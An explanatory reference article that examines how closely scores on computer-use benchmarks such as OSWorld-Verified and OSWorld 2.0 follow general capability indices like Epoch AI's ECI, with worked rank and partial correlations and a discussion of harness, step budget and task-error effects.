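# How closely computer-use scores follow the general capability of AI models

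## Computer-use benchmarks and general capability indices

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating software, mostly through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Researchers measure these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. One popular benchmark, OSWorld, tests everyday jobs on a Linux desktop. Several organisations also publish general capability indices, which combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Computer-use scores can be expected to rise with these indices, since a model that reads and reasons well ought to manage a spreadsheet, but they may also depend on whether developers have trained the model specifically on interface work. Without that training, a model may click in the wrong place however well it reasons.

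In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored well below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on computer use, although o3 was then among the strongest general models. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, tested both models on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, and allowed up to 100 actions per task. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' results workbook, lists o3 at 23.0% of tasks solved and Sonnet 4 at 41.4%, a difference of about 66 of the 361 tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks and estimated o3's general capability at 2.51, against 2.26 for Claude Opus 4, the larger model that Anthropic released together with Sonnet 4.

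### One OSWorld task, from instruction to score

OSWorld runs every task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to a saved state after each attempt. *OSWORLD*, the 2024 paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, illustrates the procedure with a bookkeeping task. A setup script downloads a spreadsheet and several images of receipts to the machine, then opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc, a free counterpart to Excel. The agent, starting partway through someone's work, must update the sheet with the recent transactions from the folder. Xie and colleagues prepared 302 such starting states for their 369 tasks.

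At each step the agent receives an observation, which in the simplest setting is a screenshot of the desktop. Some agents also receive the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the windows, buttons and labels on the screen, or work from that text alone. The agent responds with a short command. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at that point on the screen, and other commands move the pointer, drag, scroll, type text or press key combinations such as Ctrl+C. The agent can also choose WAIT to let a slow program catch up, DONE to declare the task finished, or FAIL to declare it impossible. FAIL is the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks, which are infeasible by design, usually because the instruction calls for a feature that the software lacks.

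For the bookkeeping task, an agent working through the interface has to open the receipts, read the dates and amounts, return to the spreadsheet, find the first free row and type the entries. Much of this is ordinary reading and reasoning, but after a model has correctly decided which cell to fill, it must still output that cell's coordinates. Finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction or an intended action refers to is called grounding.

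Xie and colleagues found that the models of 2024 were poor at computer use. They also tested how much success depended on the look of the screen, using 28 tasks on which one of their agents did well, succeeding 50.79% of the time. They moved the windows, shrank them or cluttered the screen with irrelevant software before the agent began. Success fell in all three conditions, to 15.04% in the worst. The tasks had not changed, so the drop came from handling the interface.

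Scoring begins when the agent ends the task or runs out of steps. For the bookkeeping task, an evaluation script brings the spreadsheet window to the front, retrieves the file from the virtual machine and fetches a reference copy with the correct entries. It then compares specified ranges of cells, allowing some harmless differences. The task scores 1 if the cells match and 0 otherwise, though some scripts for other tasks give partial credit. Other tasks need other checks, such as whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser's data, and the original release contains 134 different evaluation functions. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

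The script checks only the final state of the machine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that inspected every OSWorld task for a review of the benchmark, notes that an agent loses no points for reaching that state in an unexpected way. An agent that writes the transactions into the file with a few lines of Python passes the same check as one that clicks on every cell. An OSWorld score therefore measures completed desktop work and only partly reflects skill with a mouse.

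To gauge the tasks' difficulty, Xie and colleagues gave them to computer science students who hadn't seen them or the software before. The students solved 72.36%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The best agent in the paper solved 12.24%.

### Harness and step budget

A model operates a computer through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and may add tools or helper models. Some harnesses only pass screenshots to the model and mouse commands back. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a more elaborate one with two channels into the same virtual machine: a server that clicks, types and drags, and a command-line role that inspects files and runs scripts. An agent with the second channel can skip much of the interface, so its score reflects the harness as well as the model.

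The step budget is the largest number of actions an agent may take on one task. Xie and colleagues allowed 15, which they considered enough for most tasks. Entries on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard mostly use 15, 50 or 100, and the choice can affect scores as much as a new generation of models. Yutori reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

A larger step budget does not always raise the score, however. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) quotes the higher figure, but the lower one should be used for comparison with o3's 23.0%, because o3 reached that score only with 100 steps.

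### What the main benchmarks contain

OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 revision of OSWorld, keeps the original 369 tasks, with repairs to instructions, websites and checking scripts. Eight of them depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly, so the maintainers also accept results on the other 361. Most tasks are short and use one application, such as a browser, an image editor or an office program, while about a quarter require several applications.

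OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a separate benchmark from the first OSWorld. It has 108 long professional tasks, each of which takes a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents average more than 250 steps, compared with fewer than 30 on the first OSWorld. Most tasks require information from at least two applications or services. The benchmark uses 31 purpose-built websites to avoid the changes that occur on live sites, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions. Tasks have an average of 27.25 scoring checkpoints, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. The binary score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score averages the credit earned along the way. Epoch AI's chart uses the binary score with the default budget of 500 steps.

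WebArena has 812 browser tasks generated from 241 templates, and VisualWebArena, which emphasizes tasks that involve images, has 910 from 314 templates. Both let the agent act on working websites. Mind2Web has 2,350 examples but no executable environment, so a model cannot try an action and see what happens. Web tasks are easier for people, though not necessarily for machines. On 100 WebArena tasks, Xie and colleagues measured a human success rate of 88% and a median time of 35 seconds. AndroidWorld and MobileWorld test agents on tasks in mobile apps, where taps and swipes replace the mouse.

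### Three classes of leaderboard entry

The *OSWorld* project page divides entries on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard into three classes. A general model has broad capabilities, such as conversation and coding, and can also use a computer when prompted. A specialised model is trained specifically to operate computers, with other abilities out of scope. An agentic framework combines one or more models in a structured workflow. Often, a large general model plans the next step and a smaller model, trained for grounding, finds the place to click.

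Only the entries for general and specialised models allow models to be compared. A framework's score measures the whole system, so the same model can score much higher or lower depending on the rest of the framework. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 66.0% and 76.3% in four different frameworks, all at 100 steps and without a second planning model. The effect is larger for o3, whose score rose to between 51.0% and 56.0% in frameworks that gave it help. Ranking models by those entries would make o3 appear much better at using computers than Claude Sonnet 4, although the improvement came from the frameworks.

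Even comparisons within the first two classes need some caution, because a few general and specialised entries can use coding actions, and one early specialised entry also reads the accessibility tree. Yutori's page therefore includes a narrower table of models that work without either aid, which is better for comparing them if the step budgets match.

The distinction between general and specialised models is also not firm. The workbook classes one version of ByteDance's UI-TARS as a general model and its successor as a specialised one, while XLANG Lab's announcement treats UI-TARS as specialised throughout. The general label describes the range of things a model can do, so a model with that label may still have received interface training.

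### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The comparison also needs a general capability index, which would be easy to build if every developer tested every model on the same benchmarks, but they don't. Old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models, and new ones are so hard that old models all score near zero. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

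Their solution is to estimate the models and the benchmarks together, on one scale. Each model *m* has a capability C, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D, and each benchmark also has a slope *a*. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the term in brackets is zero and the expected score is 50%. Models well below that point score close to 0% and models well above it score close to 100%, and in both regions even a sizeable change in capability barely changes the score. The slope determines how sharply the score rises between them. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model tends to either fail or pass nearly all of them.

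Ho and colleagues then fit C, D and *a* to the real scores by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The data alone do not determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if one adds the same constant to every C and D, or doubles every C and D and halves every slope. To set the scale, they give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

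At its high reasoning setting, o3 has a capability C of 2.51, so its expected WinoGrande score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.51)), or 92.5%. Claude Opus 4, with C at 2.26, has an expected score of 90.6%. A harder benchmark might have a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 5 (both values are invented for illustration). The formula would then use 5 × (2.51 − 2.4) = 0.55 in place of 2.51 for o3, and 5 × (2.26 − 2.4) = −0.70 in place of 2.26 for Claude Opus 4, giving expected scores of 63.4% and 33.2%. The same 0.25 gap in capability produces a difference of about 2 points on WinoGrande and 30 on the harder benchmark.

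| Model | Capability C | Expected score on WinoGrande (D = 0, a = 1) | Expected score on the invented benchmark (D = 2.4, a = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 90.6% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 90.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85.4% | 4.1% |

The models are in the same order in both columns because, with a positive slope, a model with higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty. But on OSWorld-Verified, with 100 steps each, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% of the tasks and o3 solved 23.0%. No combination of difficulty and positive slope can reproduce that result from the capabilities in the table. Differences in reasoning settings between the two sets of tests might account for some of it. The rest is a residual, the part of a model's score that its general capability does not predict.

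Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that a single number can represent a model's capability, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly true. Predictions based on this assumption work fairly well for benchmarks with plenty of data, accounting for 81% of the variation on average in those with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things. Computer use is a likely area for such differences.

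The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, and it uses a more readable scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model's score may shift slightly when new results arrive, because Epoch AI fits all the results jointly.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an ECI, which is likely to exclude small interface models whose developers publish few other results. A list of models with both an ECI and an OSWorld score will therefore consist mostly of general models and often omit the specialised ones, where a gap between computer-use ability and general capability would be easiest to see. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

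### A second index with different weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses a simpler method than the ECI. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, chooses the weights itself, whereas a benchmark's influence in the ECI depends on the fitted difficulties and slopes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 divides nine evaluations among knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, each of which counts for a quarter of the total. Two evaluations in which the model works through a terminal, one in coding and one in science, together make up 25% of the index. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which compares models released years apart using item response theory, the statistical approach that the ECI resembles.

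None of the nine evaluations in the index has the model operate a graphical interface. The closest is AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the index and has models complete office workflows in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Salesforce and Google Sheets. The model sends structured requests directly to each program instead of clicking through screens. If OSWorld scores still rise with the index, the reason would have to be abilities that both kinds of work require, or developers training for both at once, since the two share no graphical interface tasks.

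## What it means for one score to track another

People who say that computer-use scores track general capability may mean any of three things. One is that both have risen over the years. Another is that among models released at about the same time, the more capable models in general are also better at operating a computer. The third, and strongest, is that making a given model more capable in general will raise its computer-use score. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first can be true even if the other two are false.

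Both scores have risen. The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 solved 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, and by August 2026 Yutori listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Some of that gain comes from larger step budgets, but going from 15 steps to 100 added only 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over about the same period, the highest ECI in Epoch AI's data rose from 127.61, for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, to 162.48, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This rise isn't built into the index, because Ho and colleagues' method doesn't use a model's release date or the amount of computing power that went into it.

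However, most pairs of AI benchmarks would pass the same test, because newer models do better on nearly everything. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models that exist when people create them, so two measures may move together because of how researchers built them. For example, progress seemed to speed up in 2024 on both the ECI and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI agents can complete, but the essay suggests that this agreement may come from a shared flaw in measurement.

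### Rising together while disagreeing every year

The following figures are invented. They show nine models, three from each of three years.

| Year | Model | General index | Computer-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 110 | 14% |
| 1 | B | 112 | 12% |
| 1 | C | 114 | 10% |
| 2 | D | 130 | 44% |
| 2 | E | 132 | 42% |
| 2 | F | 134 | 40% |
| 3 | G | 150 | 74% |
| 3 | H | 152 | 72% |
| 3 | I | 154 | 70% |

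Every model beats all the models of earlier years on both measures, so the two scores rise together over time. But within each year, the ranking on one measure is the exact reverse of the ranking on the other. Someone who chose a third-year model by its general index would pick I, the worst of the three at computer use. This could happen if developers had more computing power and data every year, but those who put the most resources into reasoning put the least into interface work.

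Rank correlation puts a number on this kind of agreement. One ranks the models on each measure, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and adds up the squares of the differences. For *n* models without ties, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

Rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Epoch AI uses it for its own comparisons because benchmark scores flatten out as models approach the top of the scale, so the relationship between two benchmarks is rarely a straight line.

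In the invented table, two models in each year differ by two places between the two rankings, and the middle one has the same place in both. The squared differences add up to 24, so ρ across all the years is 1 − 144/720 = 0.80. Within any single year, ρ is −1. Two scores can therefore correlate highly over several years and still rank the models a buyer would be choosing between in opposite orders.

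### The calculation for twelve real models

Yutori's narrower table, which includes only models without extra aids, has 20 general models with results at 100 steps, and 12 of them also have an ECI. The OSWorld-Verified scores below come from Yutori, and the ECI values and release dates come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The ranks, and all calculations from them in the rest of the section, are this reference's own.

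| Model | Released | ECI | OSWorld-Verified | ECI rank | OSWorld rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 86.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.59 | 83.4% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.33 | 80.7% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 147.76 | 75.2% | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | June 2026 | 148.30 | 73.3% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
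| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.00 | 73.1% | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 152.16 | 72.1% | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.22 | 63.3% | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.93 | 62.9% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 142.32 | 41.4% | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.80 | 35.6% | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
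| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 23.0% | 9 | 12 | −3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 40) / (12 × 143) = 1 − 240/1716 = 0.86. This correlation is strong, though only slightly higher than the 0.80 for the invented models.

The three models that XLANG Lab tested in July 2025 give a very different result. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet second and o3 third. On the ECI, o3 ranks first, Claude Sonnet 4 second and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third. The rank differences are 1, 1 and −2, and their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Among these three, the models with higher general capability tended, if anything, to be worse at computer use.

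But a correlation across three models is very weak evidence. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, and three of those give a correlation of −0.5 or lower, so chance alone would produce a result this low half the time. The correlation is also negative only because of o3. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the correlation to 1.

The correlation for all twelve models is more certain but still imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.55 to 0.96, and even this range is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when Anthropic made six of them. The ECI ranks are also uncertain. Five models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Qwen 3.7 Plus, lie within 1.4 ECI points of each other, and their 90% intervals all overlap. Depending on their true order, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.92. Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, which uses an earlier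 edition of the index, includes eight of the twelve models in the same order, which is mildly reassuring.

Models that would score poorly may also be missing from the table, because developers now have to arrange verified results with the OSWorld team and have little reason to do so if they expect a poor score. The narrower table has no general model from Google and none from OpenAI since o3. If the missing models include strong general models that are bad at computer use, the correlation will look stronger than it is.

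### Residuals

Rank correlation counts places, and so it understates how badly a single model can miss. In the table o3 is only three places too low. To see the size of the miss, one can draw the straight line that best fits the twelve points and use it to predict each model's score:

predicted OSWorld-Verified score = 64.2 + 2.32 × (ECI − 150.33).

The line predicts 56.6% for o3, which actually scored 23.0%, so its residual is about −34 points. For MiniMax M3, the prediction is 58.2% and the residual is +17 points. The line accounts for 56% of the variation in scores. It is crude, since it would predict scores above 100% at high enough ECIs, but o3's shortfall also shows up without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has almost the same ECI as o3 (146.93 against 147.06) and solved 62.9% of the tasks with the same step budget.

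A residual could come from interface training, noise in the scores, or a mismatch in settings, and the residual alone doesn't show which. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index takes each model's highest score on every benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model thinks. The leaderboard records one configuration, so a model's ECI can reflect long reasoning that the model did not use in the OSWorld test.

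Epoch AI publishes something close to a residual for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its index for each subject shows the general ECI that a model's results in that subject would imply. In its example, a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall level would suggest. A computer-use version would give o3 a score well below its general ECI of 147.

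### Holding the release date constant

The twelve models came out over 17 months, and newer models tend to have both higher ECIs and higher OSWorld scores. Release date is therefore a confounder, a third factor that can make two measures agree even if neither affects the other. Partial correlation is a way to take it out. It removes from each measure the part that release date predicts and correlates what is left:

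ρ(E, O | T) = (ρ_EO − ρ_ET × ρ_OT) / √((1 − ρ_ET²) × (1 − ρ_OT²)),

where E is the ECI, O is the OSWorld-Verified score and T is the release date. All three correlations use ranks. For the twelve models, ρ_EO is 0.860, ρ_ET is 0.874 and ρ_OT is 0.965. The top of the fraction is 0.860 − 0.874 × 0.965, or about 0.017, and the bottom is about 0.127. The result is 0.13.

Holding release date constant removes almost all of the original 0.86 correlation between ECI and OSWorld score. When the ECI is held constant instead, the correlation between release date and OSWorld score is still 0.86. In this group, a model's release date predicts its computer-use score better than its general capability does.

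General capability may still matter. Release date stands in for everything that improved over those months, including general capability itself, so holding it constant also removes part of any real effect. The two measures are also so closely tied that very little variation remains to compare. The approximate 95% range for the 0.13 estimate runs from −0.5 to 0.7, and dropping o3 alone raises the estimate to 0.30. The data can't separate the effect of general capability from that of other things that changed with time, such as the amount of interface training.

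### Restriction of range

One alternative is to compare only models of the same age, but correlations fall when the models being compared are similar to each other, even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

Suppose a computer-use score is the sum of two unrelated parts, one that follows general capability and one that reflects everything else. If the capability part has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points and the other part 10, the correlation between general capability and the score is 20 / √(20² + 10²) = 0.89. In a group of more similar models, the capability part might have a standard deviation of only 5 points. If the other part still varies as much as before, the correlation drops to 5 / √(5² + 10²) = 0.45, even though a given gain in general capability raises the score by the same amount in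 both groups.

Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI's other example, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks may well rank some of them differently.

The effect is large in the OSWorld table. For the eight models of 2026, the rank correlation with the ECI is 0.67, slightly below the value of about 0.74 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level with eight models. The three strongest models have by far the highest ECIs and also the highest OSWorld scores. Among the other five, the correlation is −0.4. Their ECIs lie between 147.76 and 152.16, a range in which the index can't reliably rank models, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that stronger models are worse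 at computer use.

A fair test would need models from the same few months that differ widely in general capability, all run in the same harness. Epoch AI lists twelve models released in July 2026, with scores ranging from 145.19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 161.59 for Claude Opus 5. That range is wider than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Muse Spark 1.1. But only two of the twelve, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 5, appear in Yutori's narrower table.

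### OSWorld is part of the index

Some of the correlation may also come from how the index is built. If a benchmark is one of the inputs to an index, a model that does well on the benchmark gets a higher index value for that reason alone. This part-whole problem applies to the ECI, because the 59 benchmarks in its current fit include both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. The set changes over time, and Epoch AI's *Overview* listed the number as 41 in June 2026. The ECI values of September 2026 probably already reflect some of the OSWorld results that the worked example compares them with.

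How much this matters depends on how many other benchmarks a model has results for. If an index were a plain average of *k* equally variable, uncorrelated benchmarks, each benchmark would still have a correlation of 1/√k with the index. With 59 benchmarks that correlation is only 0.13, but with four, the minimum for an ECI, it is 0.5.

Real benchmarks correlate with each other, which makes the built-in share smaller. If every pair had a correlation of 0.7, close to what Epoch AI has typically found, one benchmark in an average of 59 would correlate at 0.840 with the whole average and at 0.834 with the average of the other 58. With only four benchmarks, the figures would be 0.88 and 0.78. Including OSWorld therefore adds almost nothing to the correlation when models have dozens of results, and perhaps 0.1 when they have very few. The ECI is not a plain average, so these figures only indicate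 the likely size of the effect.

The overlap also makes residuals look smaller. A poor OSWorld result slightly lowers o3's ECI, which lowers the OSWorld score predicted from it and brings that prediction closer to the actual score.

Epoch AI publishes the code for the index, so the clean solution is to refit the index without the two OSWorld benchmarks and repeat the comparison. Another option is to use an index with no graphical interface tasks, such as the one from Artificial Analysis. That removes the direct overlap but not the effect of release date.

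### Why a correlation does not show a cause

Even if models with higher ECIs were better at computer use than other models of the same age, that wouldn't show that raising a model's general capability improves its computer use. The companies with the most money can afford both the best general training and the most interface training, so their models would score higher on both measures even if general training did nothing for computer use. In that case, a smaller company that copied only the general training would see no improvement in its models' computer use.

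A weak correlation between general capability and computer-use scores among models of the same age doesn't rule out an effect of general training on computer use. General training might improve every model's computer use while large differences in interface training hide the improvement. The o3 result is compatible with this, because a less capable model with the same lack of interface skill might have solved even fewer tasks.

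Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. Anthropic's six models in the table rank in the same order on both measures, a rank correlation of 1. But a developer can change many things between releases, including model size, data and the amount of interface training, so the sequence can't show which change produced the gain.

Stronger evidence would come from an experiment on a single model. Researchers would train one copy further on mathematics or science, with no interface material, and then run it on the same OSWorld tasks as the original, in the same harness and with the same step budget. For comparison, they would train a second copy on an equal amount of interface material. The result would still apply mainly to the kind of training they tested. Developers can raise a model's ECI by making it larger, giving it more text to learn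 from or training it to reason for longer, and each could have a different effect on its ability to find the right button.

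## How far computer-use benchmarks agree with one another

The worked example of twelve models treated every OSWorld score as exact, but a model's score can change by several points because of chance, the version of the tasks or the software around the model. Random errors weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between computer-use scores and general capability may be stronger than the measured one. But errors can also strengthen a correlation if they favour newer models.

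### The attenuation formula

Statisticians call the weakening attenuation. Its size depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the models. A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no error, and 0 means that they contain nothing else. For two measures,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

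Suppose the true correlation between computer-use ability and general capability is 0.90, and the reliability is 0.70 for the computer-use scores and 0.90 for the general index. The square root of 0.70 × 0.90 is 0.79, so the observed correlation would be 0.90 × 0.79 = 0.71. Even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only 0.79.

The formula assumes that the errors in each measure are random and unrelated to the errors in the other. It applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

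Reliability also depends on which models are compared. For entries with repeated runs, Yutori lists standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.2 points. The twelve models' scores in the worked example have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so reliability would be about 0.99 even with run-to-run errors of 2.2 points. But four of those models, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% to MiniMax M3 at 75.2%, are within about 3 points of each other. Each of these four scores comes from a single run, and a second run could easily change their order.

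### Changes and errors in OSWorld's tasks

Repeating a run doesn't reveal problems in the tasks. For its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI had one author inspect every task and a second check a random sample. The July 2025 revision had changed most of the instructions and checking scripts. By the time of the review, when the best scores were just under 70%, the maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions again. Epoch AI calls such changes highly unusual for a benchmark that is supposed to stay fixed.

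If the corrections made impossible tasks possible, later models would score higher without being any better. Later models also tend to have higher ECIs, so this could make the correlation between the two measures too high. But the corrections can't explain most of the progress. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% in July 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% a year later, and changes to a tenth of the tasks could account for at most 10 of those 45 points.

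About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for the next weekend, and the grading script checks for particular elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranged the page, no agent could pass. Two models tested in different months may therefore face different tasks even when the instructions haven't changed.

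Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some reference answers are wrong, and some scripts are too strict or too lax. In one task, the agent must look up rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script also requires noon pickup and return times, which aren't in the instruction. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, and the script accepts any smaller value, including an unreadable 10%.

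A task error that makes every model fail lowers all the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Errors distort the ranking when a model passes or fails the task depending on how it happens to approach it. These errors matter more as scores rise. Claude Fable 5 failed only 14% of the tasks, so if a tenth of the benchmark still has serious errors, defective tasks may determine much of the ranking among the strongest models.

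Many instructions are also ambiguous. In one presentation task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, the center and the left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to groups, so the instruction might cover the whole group. The intended answer was to align only the text in the top box, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether a reasonable person could work that out.

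Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people solved 72% of the original version. But this limit covers only the tasks people failed because of ambiguity, and they may have guessed correctly on other ambiguous tasks. The reviewers also found that the more someone knew about the usual standards for slides, images or code, the less often the instructions seemed hopelessly unclear. General models may have the same advantage. If so, OSWorld scores would follow general capability partly because good guesses about what people mean raise the score.

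### Step budget and harness

The step budget can change a score far more than chance does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gained 20 points between 15 and 100 steps. But if every model has the same budget, the size of that budget barely affects the ranking. Yutori's narrower table has 17 models with results at both 15 and 100 steps. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98, and no model moves by more than two places.

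Comparing scores from different step budgets can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenCUA-72B, a specialised model from the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI, scored 45.0% with 100 steps, slightly more than the 42.9% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with 15. With equal budgets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ahead by 4 points at 15 steps and by 18 at 100.

The harness is harder to match because developers rarely publish every detail of theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the OSWorld maintainers' run of March 2026, close to the 72.5% listed by LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 then raised Sonnet 4.6's score to 78.5%. Anthropic had fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen and raised the limit on how much the model can write in one turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text). The company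 concluded that it had been underreporting the model's performance.

The revised harness may not explain the whole gap between 72.1% and 78.5%. Both runs allowed 100 steps, but Anthropic used its highest reasoning setting and averaged five runs, while the maintainers' figure comes from a single run. Another model's results suggest that the harness does matter. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4% when Anthropic retested it on the revised harness, according to Steel.dev, which collects published results.

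A change of this size is enough to alter the correlation with general capability. Among the eight 2026 models in the worked example, the rank correlation between OSWorld-Verified and the ECI was 0.67. Replacing only Claude Sonnet 4.6's score with 78.5% moves the model from seventh place to fourth and raises the correlation to 0.83. This is unfair to the other developers, whose models might also score higher with a better harness, but it shows how much a correlation across eight models can depend on one company's software.

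The scoring rule makes the largest difference to OSWorld 2.0 scores. According to Steel.dev, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% under partial scoring and 20.6% under binary scoring in the same run. When different organisations use the same rule, their results agree well. OpenAI reported a partial score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, measured 62.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's figure and the benchmark team's differ by less than a percentage point.

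### Human votes compared with automatic checks

A repeatable score may still reflect the quirks of one benchmark. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents by a very different method, based on people's own tasks and preferences. A user chooses Windows or Linux, sets up the desktop and writes a task. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual machines, and the user watches the recordings and votes for one agent or a tie.

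Wang and colleagues kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents and converted them into Elo ratings, in which the difference between two agents' ratings gives the expected chance that one beats the other. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 and UI-TARS-1.5 third with 1092. That gap implies that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to UI-TARS-1.5 about 61% of the time, not counting ties.

Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" relative to fixed benchmarks. They compare their ranking of five agents with the ranking on OSWorld. For four of those agents, they also compare it with the rankings on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, which both test agents on websites.

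| Agent | Arena rank | OSWorld rank | WebVoyager rank | Online-Mind2Web rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The arena and OSWorld rank these five agents in the same order, except that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 are swapped, and the rank correlation is 0.9. The arena ranks in the table come from the published leaderboard, but Wang and colleagues' comparison chart swaps Operator and UI-TARS-1.5, which would lower the correlation to 0.7. Either way, the two tests mostly agree on these agents.

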